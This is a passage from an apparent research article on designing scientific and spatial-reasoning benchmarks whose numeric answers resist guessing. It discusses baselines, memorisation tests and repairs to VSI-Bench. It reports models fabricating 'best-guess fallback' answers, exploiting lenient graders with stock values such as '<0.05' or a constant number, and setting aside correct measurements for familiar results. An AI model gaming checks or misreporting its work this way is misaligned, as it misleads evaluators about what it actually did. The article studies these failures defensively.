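Two recent systems generate scientific data and answers from seeds, but differ in how much they control the values of those answers. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) creates a complete research project from one seed, with folders, data files and questions. A small language model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, invents the project and its variables. It chooses a probability distribution with plausible parameters for each independent variable and writes a Python function to calculate each dependent variable. A separate program writes the questions and computes the answers from the generated data.

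Bentham and Srikumar's generator records a seed and computes the true value from the finished data, but it has no exclusion zone around likely guesses. It aims for plausible values, which a model is likely to guess. In a study, 19 researchers generally found the values realistic. Bentham and Srikumar suggest that future versions could create data that contradict what models expect.

A cap in one of the generated functions can remove unusual values. The function calculates how fast yeast consumes glucose and limits the result to 2.0 grams per litre per hour, the top of the typical range according to a comment in the code. For one possible combination of conditions, the formula gives about 4.2 before the cap. Unless the random noise is very large, almost every row with those conditions will contain exactly 2.0, so the median will also be 2.0.

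The same function also departs from expectations by accident. According to its comments, consumption should peak at around 30 °C, but the formula gives a higher value at 35 °C. A model that relied on the biology would get this wrong.

InfiniteScienceGym limits guessing mainly by grading counts strictly. The number of rows in each file follows a normal distribution, so counts cluster around one value, but an answer has to match exactly. In one example, Gemma 3 27B read a 163-row file without counting the rows in code and answered 157. The grader rejected this answer, which would have passed with a 5% tolerance.

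The rule for continuous answers is looser. Each question asks for two, three or four significant digits, and the grader compares one digit fewer. If a question asks for two digits and the true value is 0.84, an answer of 0.81 would count as correct because both begin with 0.8. (A worked example in the paper compares three digits when the question asks for three, so the actual code may be stricter.)

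The easiest way to pass items without looking at the data is to always answer "not possible" instead of guessing a number. This would score 27.8%, because 139 of the 500 questions in the evaluation had no answer and "not possible" was the correct response. On the original wording of the questions, Qwen3 4B Instruct scored 26.5% and Gemma 3 27B scored 24.2%, both below that score. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 49.2%.

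PARAMETR-Bench, a framework for testing agents on physics analyses, is designed with more attention to likely guesses. A seed determines the data and the true values, and the program automatically inserts those values and the accepted intervals into the grading questions. In one task, the model estimates the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, from simulated observations of galaxies. The generator draws the constant from a distribution whose mean differs from real measurements, so a model that answers with the published value will usually fail. In a particle-physics task, the generator draws a new mass and decay width for an unknown particle each time.

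Shifting the mean makes the familiar value less likely, but without a rejection step some draws can still land near it. Suppose the generator drew the Hubble constant from a normal distribution with mean 85 and standard deviation 8, in km/s/Mpc, and the task accepted errors of up to 3. The familiar answer of 70 would pass about 5% of the time. A model that had learned the new mean could answer 85 and pass about 29% of the time. A uniform distribution over a wide range would make such a guess less likely to pass.

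### Do fresh instances stay unpredictable?

Supporters of generated tests argue that these tests cannot leak into training data as fixed tests do. Eisner calls this protection "structural" because there is no fixed set of questions to leak, but concedes that a laboratory could train a model on the generator itself, which would weaken the claim. Bentham and Srikumar similarly warn that generated data may contain patterns that future models could exploit.

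*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) explains that a fixed dataset eventually runs out of new examples, whereas a generator can supply new ones at every training step and concentrate on the cases that help most. The paper covers image tasks, but the same would apply to a published generator of measurement tasks.

Training on a generator could teach a model to take the measurement properly, which does not harm the test. It could also teach the model which true values are common, and so to guess well. In the example above, such a model could pass 7.3% of items without measuring, however many new files the designer generated. Fresh instances are therefore unpredictable only to the extent that their true values are widely spread.

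Predictable seeds are a separate weakness. InfiniteScienceGym numbers its projects by seed, and the evaluation drew its questions from the first 500. Because the code is public, anyone can regenerate those projects and compute the answers in advance. A designer can prevent this by drawing long random seeds and keeping them secret until the evaluation is over. The designer also needs to record the software versions, because regenerating identical files depends on library versions and hardware, as Bentham and Srikumar note.

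An experiment with PARAMETR-Bench may show whether published instances leak into training data. One set of seeds is public, along with the data generated from them, and a second set is private. If a future model does better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably seen the public instances in training. The first evaluation, in May 2026, used only four seeds per set for each of four tasks, so only a large difference would be noticeable.

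Even with many more seeds, the comparison would not detect a model that had learned which values the generator commonly produces. Both sets come from the same distribution, so this knowledge would help equally on each. To detect such a model, the designer could add a third set whose true values lie in a different range. A model that relies on the old range would fail on this set, while one that measures should do about as well as on the first two.

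## Baselines from models that cannot take the measurement

A model that picks at random on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time. Numeric answers have no fixed chance level. Suppose a model must report how many rows a file contains, and the grader accepts 81 different counts. A random whole number between 1 and 10,000 passes about 0.8% of the time, and one between 1 and a million passes about 0.008% of the time. The task doesn't determine which range to use, and real models don't guess by drawing at random from either.

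Designers therefore compare a model's score with baselines, which are scores possible without taking the measurement. The earlier calculations assumed that the generator and the task text work as intended. A baseline uses the finished items and the real grader, so it can also reveal a bug or a hint that the designer overlooked.

### Four baselines

The weakest baseline is a random draw from the allowed range, which uses no information except the answer format. In the review task, a random number between 0 and 1 passes 4% of the time with a tolerance of 0.02. This baseline can detect a tolerance that is far too wide or an answer with few possible values, such as a single digit, but not true values that cluster in one place.

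The constant-answer baseline is the highest score possible from giving the same number for every item. The designer finds it by trying every possible number against the true values. This score estimates the limit *p*\* from the earlier section, but on a small test the estimate is too high because the designer picks the number after seeing the true values. For example, if 20 true values are drawn uniformly between 0.40 and 0.75, some band of width 0.04 will almost always contain at least four of them, giving a score of 20% or more, although the long-run figure is 11.4%. Choosing the number on one set of seeds and scoring it on another removes this bias.

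A cross-seed baseline takes a solver's answers for one seed and grades them, item by item, against another seed's true values. It needs no new model runs. Suppose a test uses ten classifiers whose usual accuracies run from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and only the seed changes between versions. The best constant answer fits one classifier and scores about 10%. Answers from an old seed score about 87%, because each classifier's accuracy hardly moves. This baseline also detects a bug that stops the seed from affecting the answer, and it estimates the score of a model that had memorised an earlier version. It does not detect clues that change with the seed, such as a file size that reveals a count.

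The no-access baseline is the score of a model that answers without the data or tools the measurement needs. The model can draw on general knowledge, remembered results and any hints in the task's wording, so this baseline can reveal problems that the other three miss. It doesn't account for clues a model would find by opening part of the data, or for what later models will know.

The table compares the baselines on two versions of the review test. The last row uses the illustrative guesses from earlier, with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

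| Baseline | Only the seed changes | True values spread from 0.40 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Best constant answer | 99.4% | 11.4% |
| Answers from another seed | 95% | 11.1% |
| Model without access | 30% | 0.1% |

A designer who ran only the random draw would rate the two versions as equally safe. The no-access baseline uses the most information about each item, but it doesn't always score highest. In the right-hand column, the model guesses naively, and the best constant answer scores far higher.

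### ReplicationBench without code

Ye and colleagues ran a no-access test on ReplicationBench, their set of tasks from astrophysics papers. In early evaluations, experts who read the agents' work had occasionally found fabricated results, including "best-guess fallback" answers. Because the papers are published, an agent that fabricated an answer could also have been recalling the published result.

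To estimate how often such answers would pass, the researchers removed the code execution tools and made seven models submit a best guess for every task. They averaged the results over ten samples per paper, with extended reasoning ("thinking") switched off and on. The table compares these rates with the scores from the normal test, in which the models could run code.

| Model | Guesses correct, thinking off | Guesses correct, thinking on | Normal score |
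|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6% | 8.1% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1% | 5.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 22% |
| o3 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 8.0% | 14% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their set-up because every guessing rate is below 9%. That is reasonable for GPT-5, whose guesses earn about a tenth of its normal score. However, o3 and o4-mini earn more than half of their normal scores by guessing, because those scores are so low that even a modest guessing rate matters.

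The baseline shows what score a model could get by guessing, but not how often the models guessed in the normal test. The instructions for that test forbade guessing and told the agent to return "None" for anything it could not compute. The researchers saw no evidence of guessing in the final runs, which used these instructions and masked the target values in the manuscripts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher without the masking, reaching 46% in a single run, and the researchers attribute such gains to copying.

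They also caution that the measured rate is not a strict upper bound on contamination. An agent that can run code might load the data, find roughly how large the values are, and make a better guess than it could without the data. All seven models also date from 2025, and newer ones may have memorized more of the papers.

### Separating memory from guessing

Ye and colleagues call their result a memorization rate, but a model can also answer correctly without computation by making a good estimate. In one task, 864,268 stars meet the four conditions, and only a model that remembered the paper is likely to give that number. A model could estimate a more familiar quantity from general knowledge of the field.

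A low no-access score suggests that neither guessing nor memory contributes much to a model's results. For example, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks built from public notebooks, tested models without the data files. The results suggested that memorised answers were unlikely to explain the models' scores. If the no-access score is high, the designer can separate guessing from memory by generating new data for the same questions, with new true values that are about as easy to guess as the old ones, and repeating the test. Remembered answers will now be wrong, so the remaining score comes from guessing, and the drop in score estimates how much memory contributed.

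Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *See or Recall*, made this kind of comparison by asking GPT-4o questions about charts it could not see. One set of questions came from a standard 53-question test of chart reading, mostly about real data. The other set was about similar charts that a generator had filled with random data. The researchers also removed identifying words, such as company names and years, to see how much the model relied on them.

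| GPT-4o without the chart | Original charts | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Names and years included | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Names and years removed | 37.4% | 38.5% |

Most of the success without charts therefore had little to do with remembered facts. The questions were multiple choice, and the options sometimes gave away the answer. In one question about a range of values, one option covered exactly the same range as two others combined. GPT-4o chose that option, which was correct, 90% of the time without the chart or context.

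Answers to individual questions could still depend heavily on memory. When asked which website had the most visitors in 2010, GPT-4o was right in all 30 runs without the chart, but in only 30% of runs when letters replaced the company names. Memory was misleading when the chart showed randomly generated smartphone market shares. The model tended to name the company with the smallest share in reality, and it was never right without the chart.

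Another way to test for memorisation is to hide part of an item and ask the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on newly generated problems and on three existing benchmarks. All three models tested restored the hidden parts much less often in the new problems. This is evidence against memorisation of the new problems, but it doesn't show that their answers are hard to guess.

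### Should the model know that the data is missing?

A no-access test can underestimate how well a model can guess if the prompt tells it that the data is missing. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from questions about pictures. GPT-5.1 was markedly less accurate when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. In the second case, models often describe an image that isn't there and answer from the description. *MIRAGE* suggests that an explicit request to guess makes models more conservative.

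Without images and without a warning, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six benchmarks. Most of these questions offer answer options, so the figures would probably be lower for free numeric answers. But the difference between the two prompts is a reason to collect guesses both on request and after a simulated failure, as recommended earlier, and to report the higher score. (A stronger baseline trains a model on a test's public items with the data removed; the next section describes one.)

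Reports should also give results for each type of item. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains of questions about images. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. An overall average would hide the domains in which the image hardly matters. The paper also reports that for 46.1% of questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Pooling the models' answers this way helps find weak items, but 46.1% is too high a baseline for any one model because it combines the lucky answers of all five.

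### Finding guesses in transcripts

Baselines estimate whether a guess would pass. To find out whether models do guess, an evaluator can read the transcripts of their runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, published in July 2026, tests whether language models can do this reading. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 transcripts from existing benchmarks and instructions based on a rubric with four grades for guessing:

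- 0: the task or the range of answers makes guessing extremely unlikely to work.
- 1: guessing is possible in principle but not reasonable in practice.
- 2: there are so few possible answers that random or partly informed guesses could often pass.
- 3: the model clearly guessed or inferred the answer instead of doing the task, and this was enough to find it.

The audit found guessable answers in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers. Some questions had few plausible answers, such as an axis label or a colour. In other cases, the model reported a p-value as "<0.05" without completing the task, and the grader accepted it. That threshold is so common in scientific papers that it is an obvious guess. The rubric gives commonly reported p-values as an example of grade 1, where guessing is not reasonable in practice. The audit's own findings suggest that this grade is too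 lenient for conventional values.

Human graders checked 79 of the 256 transcripts the two models scanned for guessing. When grades 2 and 3 count as problems, GPT-5.4 found 93% of the problems the humans confirmed and wrongly flagged 14% of the other transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 44% and wrongly flagged 6%. The models scored 0.75 and 0.65 respectively on quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

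These figures are uncertain because the human graders confirmed only 19 problems. They could also see the scanners' output, which may have inflated their agreement with it. The scanners are probably good enough to choose transcripts for a person to read, but not to certify that a test is free of guessing.

A transcript also reveals a weakness only if a model tried to exploit it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the answer was a single digit, and the audit found the problem because a model wrote a program that always returned the same number. The number was wrong, but a guess had a 10% chance of passing. The researchers suggest running agents that try to cheat, to expose such weaknesses more often. For a measurement task, such an agent could have access to file names, file sizes and the first few rows, which would cover the clues that a no-access test leaves out.

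### How low should the guessing rate be?

Some benchmarks set a target guessing rate in advance. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires that the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics be below 1%. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and reviewers check that shortcuts generally don't work. The announcement gives no measured guessing rate, so we depend on the reviewers' judgement that the problems meet the target.

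In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) call an answer to one of their 100 research-level questions "unguessable" if a reader who is allowed several guesses, but doesn't work out any details, has no realistic chance of being right. They don't set a percentage for that chance. They admit the standard was sometimes hard to meet because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

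Allowing several guesses makes the Leipzig rule more demanding than it looks. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 20 independent guesses will include at least one right answer 18% of the time. If the model is guessing among five equally likely answers, the figure is 99%. In one stage of the evaluation, three models attempted every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, but it solved 19 of those in at most three of the 20 attempts. This pattern could come from lucky guesses or from hard questions that the model sometimes solves properly.

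*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a filter for training problems. Training rewards the model for each correct answer, so a lucky guess can reinforce bad reasoning. The developers excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. For the rest, they asked a model to guess the answer without writing out any reasoning, and removed every problem it guessed correctly within eight attempts.

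They report that eight attempts removed most of the easily guessed problems. But the filter is much looser than FrontierMath's target. A problem that independent guesses get right 10% of the time has a 43% chance of surviving eight attempts, and the chance of removal reaches 95% only when the guessing rate is at least 31%. The filter may also discard problems that the model solves by reasoning rather than guessing. This second drawback doesn't apply to measurement tasks, because reasoning can't replace missing data.

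### How many guesses are enough?

To verify a target of 1%, a designer needs about 300 guesses. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent guesses all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no passes in 300 guesses, the upper limit on the pass rate is 0.99%. Three passes in 300 would give a measured rate of 1% but an upper limit of about 2.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the designer would need about 3,000 guesses without a pass.

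The formula requires independent guesses. Suppose the 300 guesses come from ten prompt wordings with 30 calls each, and the model gives nearly the same number on every call with a given wording. The designer then has little more than ten independent guesses, and the limit for ten is 26%.

The number of guesses needed also depends on whether the designer wants to bound the average pass rate across items or the rate for each item. If a model guesses ten times on each of 30 items and never passes, the upper bound on the average rate is about 1%, but the bound for any single item is 26% because it rests on only ten guesses. For an item that would be misleading on its own, the designer needs 300 guesses on that item, or a calculation from the band and the distribution of true values.

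The same reasoning applies to transcripts, except that the reader may overlook some guesses. According to the July 2026 audit, 59 clean transcripts are enough to put the true rate of problems below 5% if the reader catches every problem. A reader who misses a fifth of the problems needs about 75 clean transcripts, and one who misses half needs about 120.

### Reporting scores beside the baseline

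A score is easier to interpret next to the score of the best constant answer and the no-access score for the same items. Refusals and missing answers should have their own column. If a test has several kinds of items, each kind should have its own baselines.

When the model and the baseline answer the same items, the designer can compare them item by item. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) does this with McNemar's test, which ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose a model with data access is right on 18 items that the no-access model gets wrong, and wrong on 6 that the no-access model gets right. If access made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the model with access would occur about 1% of the time. The test shows that access helped, but not what share of the items the model measured.

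The classical correction for guessing tries to estimate that share. It assumes that a model measures correctly on a share *m* of the items and guesses on all the others, with a success rate of *c*. Its score is then *s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*, which gives

$$m = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

With four options and random guessing, *c* is 25%, so a score of 70% is corrected to 60%. For numeric answers, *c* depends on which guesser is the baseline. If a model scores 60% on the evenly spread review test, the corrected score is 55% with the best constant answer as the baseline and almost 60% with the no-access baseline.

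A model that fails to measure an item may make a mistake in the analysis or return no answer instead of guessing. For o4-mini on ReplicationBench, a score of 14% and a guessing rate of 8.0% would give a corrected score of 6.5%. But o4-mini completed only 61% of the tasks, and the researchers found no evidence of guessing in the final runs. If it didn't guess, the correction removes more than half of the score it earned.

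The correction is also unreliable when guessing is easy. In the version of the review test that changes only the seed, the best constant answer scores 99.4%. A model that scores 99.5% would get a corrected score of about 17%, and one more error in a thousand items would bring that down to zero, even if the model had run the classifier every time. Correcting the score can't recover a difference that the test didn't measure, so the designer should change the true values or narrow the band instead.

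## Typical answers in a video measurement benchmark, and two repairs

On one task in VSI-Bench, always giving the same number scored higher than any of the first 15 models tested. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark to measure how well models understand the layout of rooms. A model watches a first-person video of an indoor scene and answers questions about it. The 288 videos come from three public collections of 3D scans, which also supplied most of the true values. The 5,130 questions are divided into eight tasks. Four are multiple choice, and four require a number: the count of one kind of object, the length of an object, the distance between two objects, or the size of the room.

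### Why always answering 2 scores 62%

Requiring an exact match would be too strict for a distance estimated from a video, so numerical answers earn partial credit through a measure called mean relative accuracy. The grader divides the error by the true value and compares the result with ten limits: 5%, 10%, and so on up to 50%. The score is the share of limits that the error stays below. For an answer *ŷ* and a true value *y*, it is

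$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau \in \{0.05,\,0.10,\,\dots,\,0.50\}} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < \tau\right)$$

where the symbol 𝟙 counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that is 12% off stays below eight of the ten limits and scores 0.8.

If the true count is 3, an answer of 2 is off by 33%. That is below the limits of 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, so it earns 0.4. If the true count is 4, the same answer is off by exactly 50%, which is not below any limit, so it earns nothing. Confusing 2 and 3 loses more credit when the guess is too high. An answer of 3 when the true count is 2 is off by 50% and earns nothing, because the grader divides the error by the true count, which is now the smaller number.

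The correct answer is 2 in 53% of the counting questions, and always answering 2 scores 62.1 out of 100. The other nine points can only be partial credit on questions where the answer is 3, so those must make up about 23% of the counting questions.

The 2025 supplement to *Thinking in Space* explains that the counting task leaves out objects that appear only once, to avoid trivial questions. This made 2 the lowest possible answer and helped make it by far the most common.

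The best of the 15 models, Gemini-1.5 Pro, scored 56.2 on counting. People scored 94.3 on a sample of 50 counting questions, according to the project page for *Thinking in Space*, so the task itself is not too hard. One model, LongVILA-8B, scored higher without the video (47.4) than with it (29.1). Without the video, it often answered 2.

### Training a model on the test

Yang and colleagues reported the 62.1 baseline themselves and also tested the models without video. The strongest models then scored lower on most tasks than always giving the most frequent answer would, which the researchers took as evidence that the video was essential. But a model that has never seen the test lacks the information that 2 is the most common answer. Training on similar questions can supply it, which makes the model the informed guesser described earlier.

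Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model can learn from a benchmark's questions and answers alone. Their test-set stress test divides the questions at random into five parts. A text-only model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions and correct answers in four parts, then answers the questions in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question an answer from a model that did not train on it. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU.

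The model never received a video, but training raised its score from 24.0 to 46.0 on the numerical questions and from 25.5 to 39.1 on the multiple-choice questions. Keeping each room's questions in the same part of the data, so that training on some could not help with the others, reduced the overall gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

An ordinary no-access test would have missed this. The untrained model scored 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image, and about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training added only 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

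Object sizes were especially predictable. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simpler statistical model, on features such as the average size of each kind of object. Without seeing the video, it scored 61.4 on the size questions, while people who saw the video had scored 60.4 on a sample of 50. The dishwashers in the test average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. If their sizes are roughly normal, an answer of 90 cm would earn full marks on about four dishwashers in five.

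Models under evaluation don't normally train on the test's answers, so 46.0 is not an estimate of what they score by guessing. But they may train on data made the same way. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its overall score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). A developer who looked only at the score with video would have concluded that the model had become much better at understanding rooms, when it could make most of that gain without seeing them.

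### Removing the guessable questions

Brown and colleagues then removed questions whose answers were easy to predict. They wrote a filter for each question type using only answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54%, and the remaining 2,362 make up VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| LLaVA-Video-7B after training | With video | Without video | Difference |
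|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Questions that remain | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

These averages imply that the model scored about 64.3 with video and 55.5 without it on the removed questions. The video therefore added just under 9 points on those questions and almost 17 on the ones that remain.

The score without video is expected to fall, because the filters target predictable answers. The difference between the two scores is more informative. As a control, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions at random, and over ten repetitions the difference stayed at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. It widened only when they used the filters to select which questions to remove.

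The effect depends on the model, though. The difference grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, which specialises in spatial questions, but changed by no more than 2.2 points for the five other models tested. Those five had already scored lower without video, so their scores had less room to fall.

Brown and colleagues also tried automatic filtering, which removes the most predictable questions in batches and recalculates predictability after each batch. At the same removal rate, it widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the hand-written filters did. They did not repeat the stress test on the smaller benchmark. They also warn that removing questions can make other answers predictable. If a filter removes enough questions with the answer 2, for example, 3 may become the best guess.

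### Rebuilding the questions

*ReVSI* (2026) describes a more thorough repair. The researchers remeasured the objects in 381 scenes from five collections and wrote new questions. They also corrected errors in the original true values, which came from imperfect 3D scans, and made sure the video frames a model receives contain what it needs to answer.

For counting, they brought back objects that appear only once and added questions about the total for two kinds of object, such as chairs and tables together. For object size, they left out objects that hardly vary, such as beds, toilets and dishwashers. Among other objects, they used few of ordinary size, keeping only 5% of chairs between 75 and 95 cm, 5% of refrigerators between 170 and 200 cm, and 0.5% of bathtubs between 150 and 170 cm. For distance, they removed all pairs of objects less than a metre apart and added more that were far apart.

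The table compares the scores from always giving the most frequent answer to each task.

| Task | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 17.4 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| Distance | 32.0 | 40.1 |

The baseline fell for three tasks but is still high for counting. It rose for distance, although the new distances look more evenly spread on a chart in metres.

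### Why distances became easier to guess

Relative tolerance explains the rise. As in the earlier counting task, a larger guess covers a wider range of true values. A guess of 1 metre earns some credit for true distances from 0.67 to 2 metres, and a guess of 3 metres earns some for distances from 2 to 6 metres. The researchers removed the short distances, which are the hardest to guess under this rule.

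In a simplified example, distances range from 0.25 to 8 metres and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the distance holds the same share of questions. The best fixed guess then has a mean relative accuracy of about 17%. Removing every distance below 1 metre raises this to about 28%, because the longest distance is now 8 times the shortest instead of 32 times, and each guess covers a larger share of the range. When the tolerance is relative, a designer therefore has to judge the spread of true values by their ratios.

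Most models also scored higher on distance in ReVSI. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability to judge long distances, combined with a measure that is more lenient at that range. The baseline, a fixed guess, also rose by 8.1 points, which suggests that a guesser could have gained that much too. GPT-5.2 gained the same amount, from 33.4 to 41.5, so its lead over the baseline stayed at 1.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro rose by 16.4 points, so its lead grew.

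### Taking the evidence away

ReVSI also tested what models answer when the evidence is missing. For object size, it replaced every frame with a black image but kept the instruction to answer from visual evidence in the video. The table gives the mean relative accuracy.

| Model | Real video | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.0 | 50.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3 | 0.7 |
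| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.6 | 0.3 |

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B score almost the same on real videos. On black videos, InternVL3.5-8B keeps more than three quarters of its score, while Qwen3-VL-8B loses almost all of its own.

The result for InternVL3.5-8B also shows that the repair left many sizes guessable. Always giving the same size scores only 17.4 on ReVSI, but this model scored 50.3 without any visual input because it can give a different typical size for each kind of object. A designer who checked only the constant-answer baseline would have thought the sizes much harder to guess than they are.

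Qwen3-VL-8B may have learned typical sizes as well as InternVL3.5-8B has. Its score of 0.7 shows that it doesn't answer with them when the whole video is black, but it might still do so when a real video shows the object poorly. InternVL3.5-8B may use visual evidence properly when there is some.

A second control supports this caution. For counting, the researchers removed only the frames showing the object and left the rest of the room visible, so the correct answer was always 0. Mean relative accuracy would require dividing by zero, so they counted exact matches over 997 questions.

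| Correct answers of 0 | Object removed | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 99.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14.7% | 17.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B almost always answered 0 when the video was black. When the video showed a room without the object, it gave a nonzero number about 65% of the time. The model may sometimes have mistaken another object for the missing one, but people never did. An ordinary-looking room seems to prompt more guessing than a black screen does. The equivalent in a measurement task with files would be to remove only the column that the model needs.

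Models with extra training on spatial questions did worst. When the object was missing, each of the six tested answered 0 in at most 8.1% of cases, and one never did. Most had trained on data generated in much the same way as VSI-Bench, where the answer to a counting question is never 0.

### How the rankings changed

On VSI-Bench, the newer open-weight models were well ahead of the proprietary ones at counting. On ReVSI, the order is reversed.

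| Counting score | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 |
| Most frequent answer | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 |

All three proprietary models scored below the fixed guess on the old benchmark and score above it on the new one. All six open-weight models tested without specialist training now score below it. The average over all tasks changed less. Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 60.5 to 60.9 while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 61.8 to 53.3, so Gemini went from just behind to well ahead.

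ReVSI attributes the open-weight models' earlier advantage to answers that were not based on the video and that the old benchmark did not penalise. The tests with missing objects fit this explanation, but ReVSI changed many things at once, including the true values, the wording and the kinds of question. Separate results for the two kinds of counting question suggest that the new questions about totals matter most. When asked to count one kind of object, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 62.4 and InternVL3.5-38B scored 67.6, within the proprietary models' range of 58.3 to 68.6. When asked for the total of two kinds, they scored 31.4 and 19.9, while the proprietary models scored between 43.8 and 67.7. A habit of answering 2 could explain the low scores, since most totals are not 2, but so could difficulty keeping track of two kinds of object.

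The proprietary models' old scores are also imprecise, because they come from a sample with only 50 counting questions. The standard error could be as large as 7 points, though the gap to the open-weight models was 13 to 29 points.

Results on VSI-Bench-Debiased, which kept the original questions, are less clear-cut. *ReTAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports counting scores of 49.6 for GPT-5.5, 44.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 41.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, had scored 70.0 on the full benchmark in the ReVSI tests. On the debiased version it loses its large lead but still scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two proprietary models.

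On ReVSI, models with specialist training lost much of their apparent progress. One of them, VST-7B, scored 72.0 for counting on VSI-Bench, compared with 36.8 for its base model. On ReVSI it scored 35.4, slightly below the base model's 36.9.

### What the repairs cost in coverage

Brown and colleagues' filters removed very different shares of each question type, including 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. An average over the remaining questions therefore gives the types different weights, and the researchers released the filtered set as a separate test, not as a replacement. Only 54 of the 378 medium-difficulty direction questions are left. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 before filtering.

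Both repairs also changed which objects the benchmarks cover. ReVSI has no size questions about doors, windows, laptops, keyboards or microwaves, and most of its chairs are unusual sizes. This makes it better at detecting guesses but less suitable for estimating how accurately a model would measure furniture in an ordinary home. A designer who needs a benchmark for both uses can keep a sample of typical objects and report the results on it separately.

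Researchers already use both repaired versions. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports results on VSI-Bench-Debiased to check that its models have not simply memorised facts such as a desk's usual width of about 1.5 metres. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) uses ReVSI as its main test of spatial reasoning, but still reports VSI-Bench scores for comparison with earlier work.

Rebuilding avoids losing questions but takes far more labour. A script that generates data can draw another value when one is too typical, whereas the ReVSI researchers had to find unusual objects in existing scans and check their dimensions by hand. They say the cost of this expert work is the main obstacle to a much larger dataset.

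## When the true value is so unusual that models disbelieve it

A designer can also move the true value too far from the likely guesses. A model may then measure correctly, reject the result as implausible, and report a more usual number. It may also treat the file as damaged or the task as a trick, and answer a different question. The grader marks these answers wrong, as it would a bad guess, even though the model took the measurement.

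### Results that models found and then set aside

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, had an agent infer physical laws from simulated observations. In one simulation, drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of the familiar 1. The agent's fit gave about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar law because it was simpler. This is a single run from an unfinished study, which so far has 20 trials with altered laws and only 2 with familiar ones for comparison. In another simulation, where the exponent for gravity was 2.3 instead of 2, agents reported the unfamiliar exponent in four of five trials.

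*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule from its spectra. Its proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. The agent noted the mismatch but still kept the structure as its final answer.

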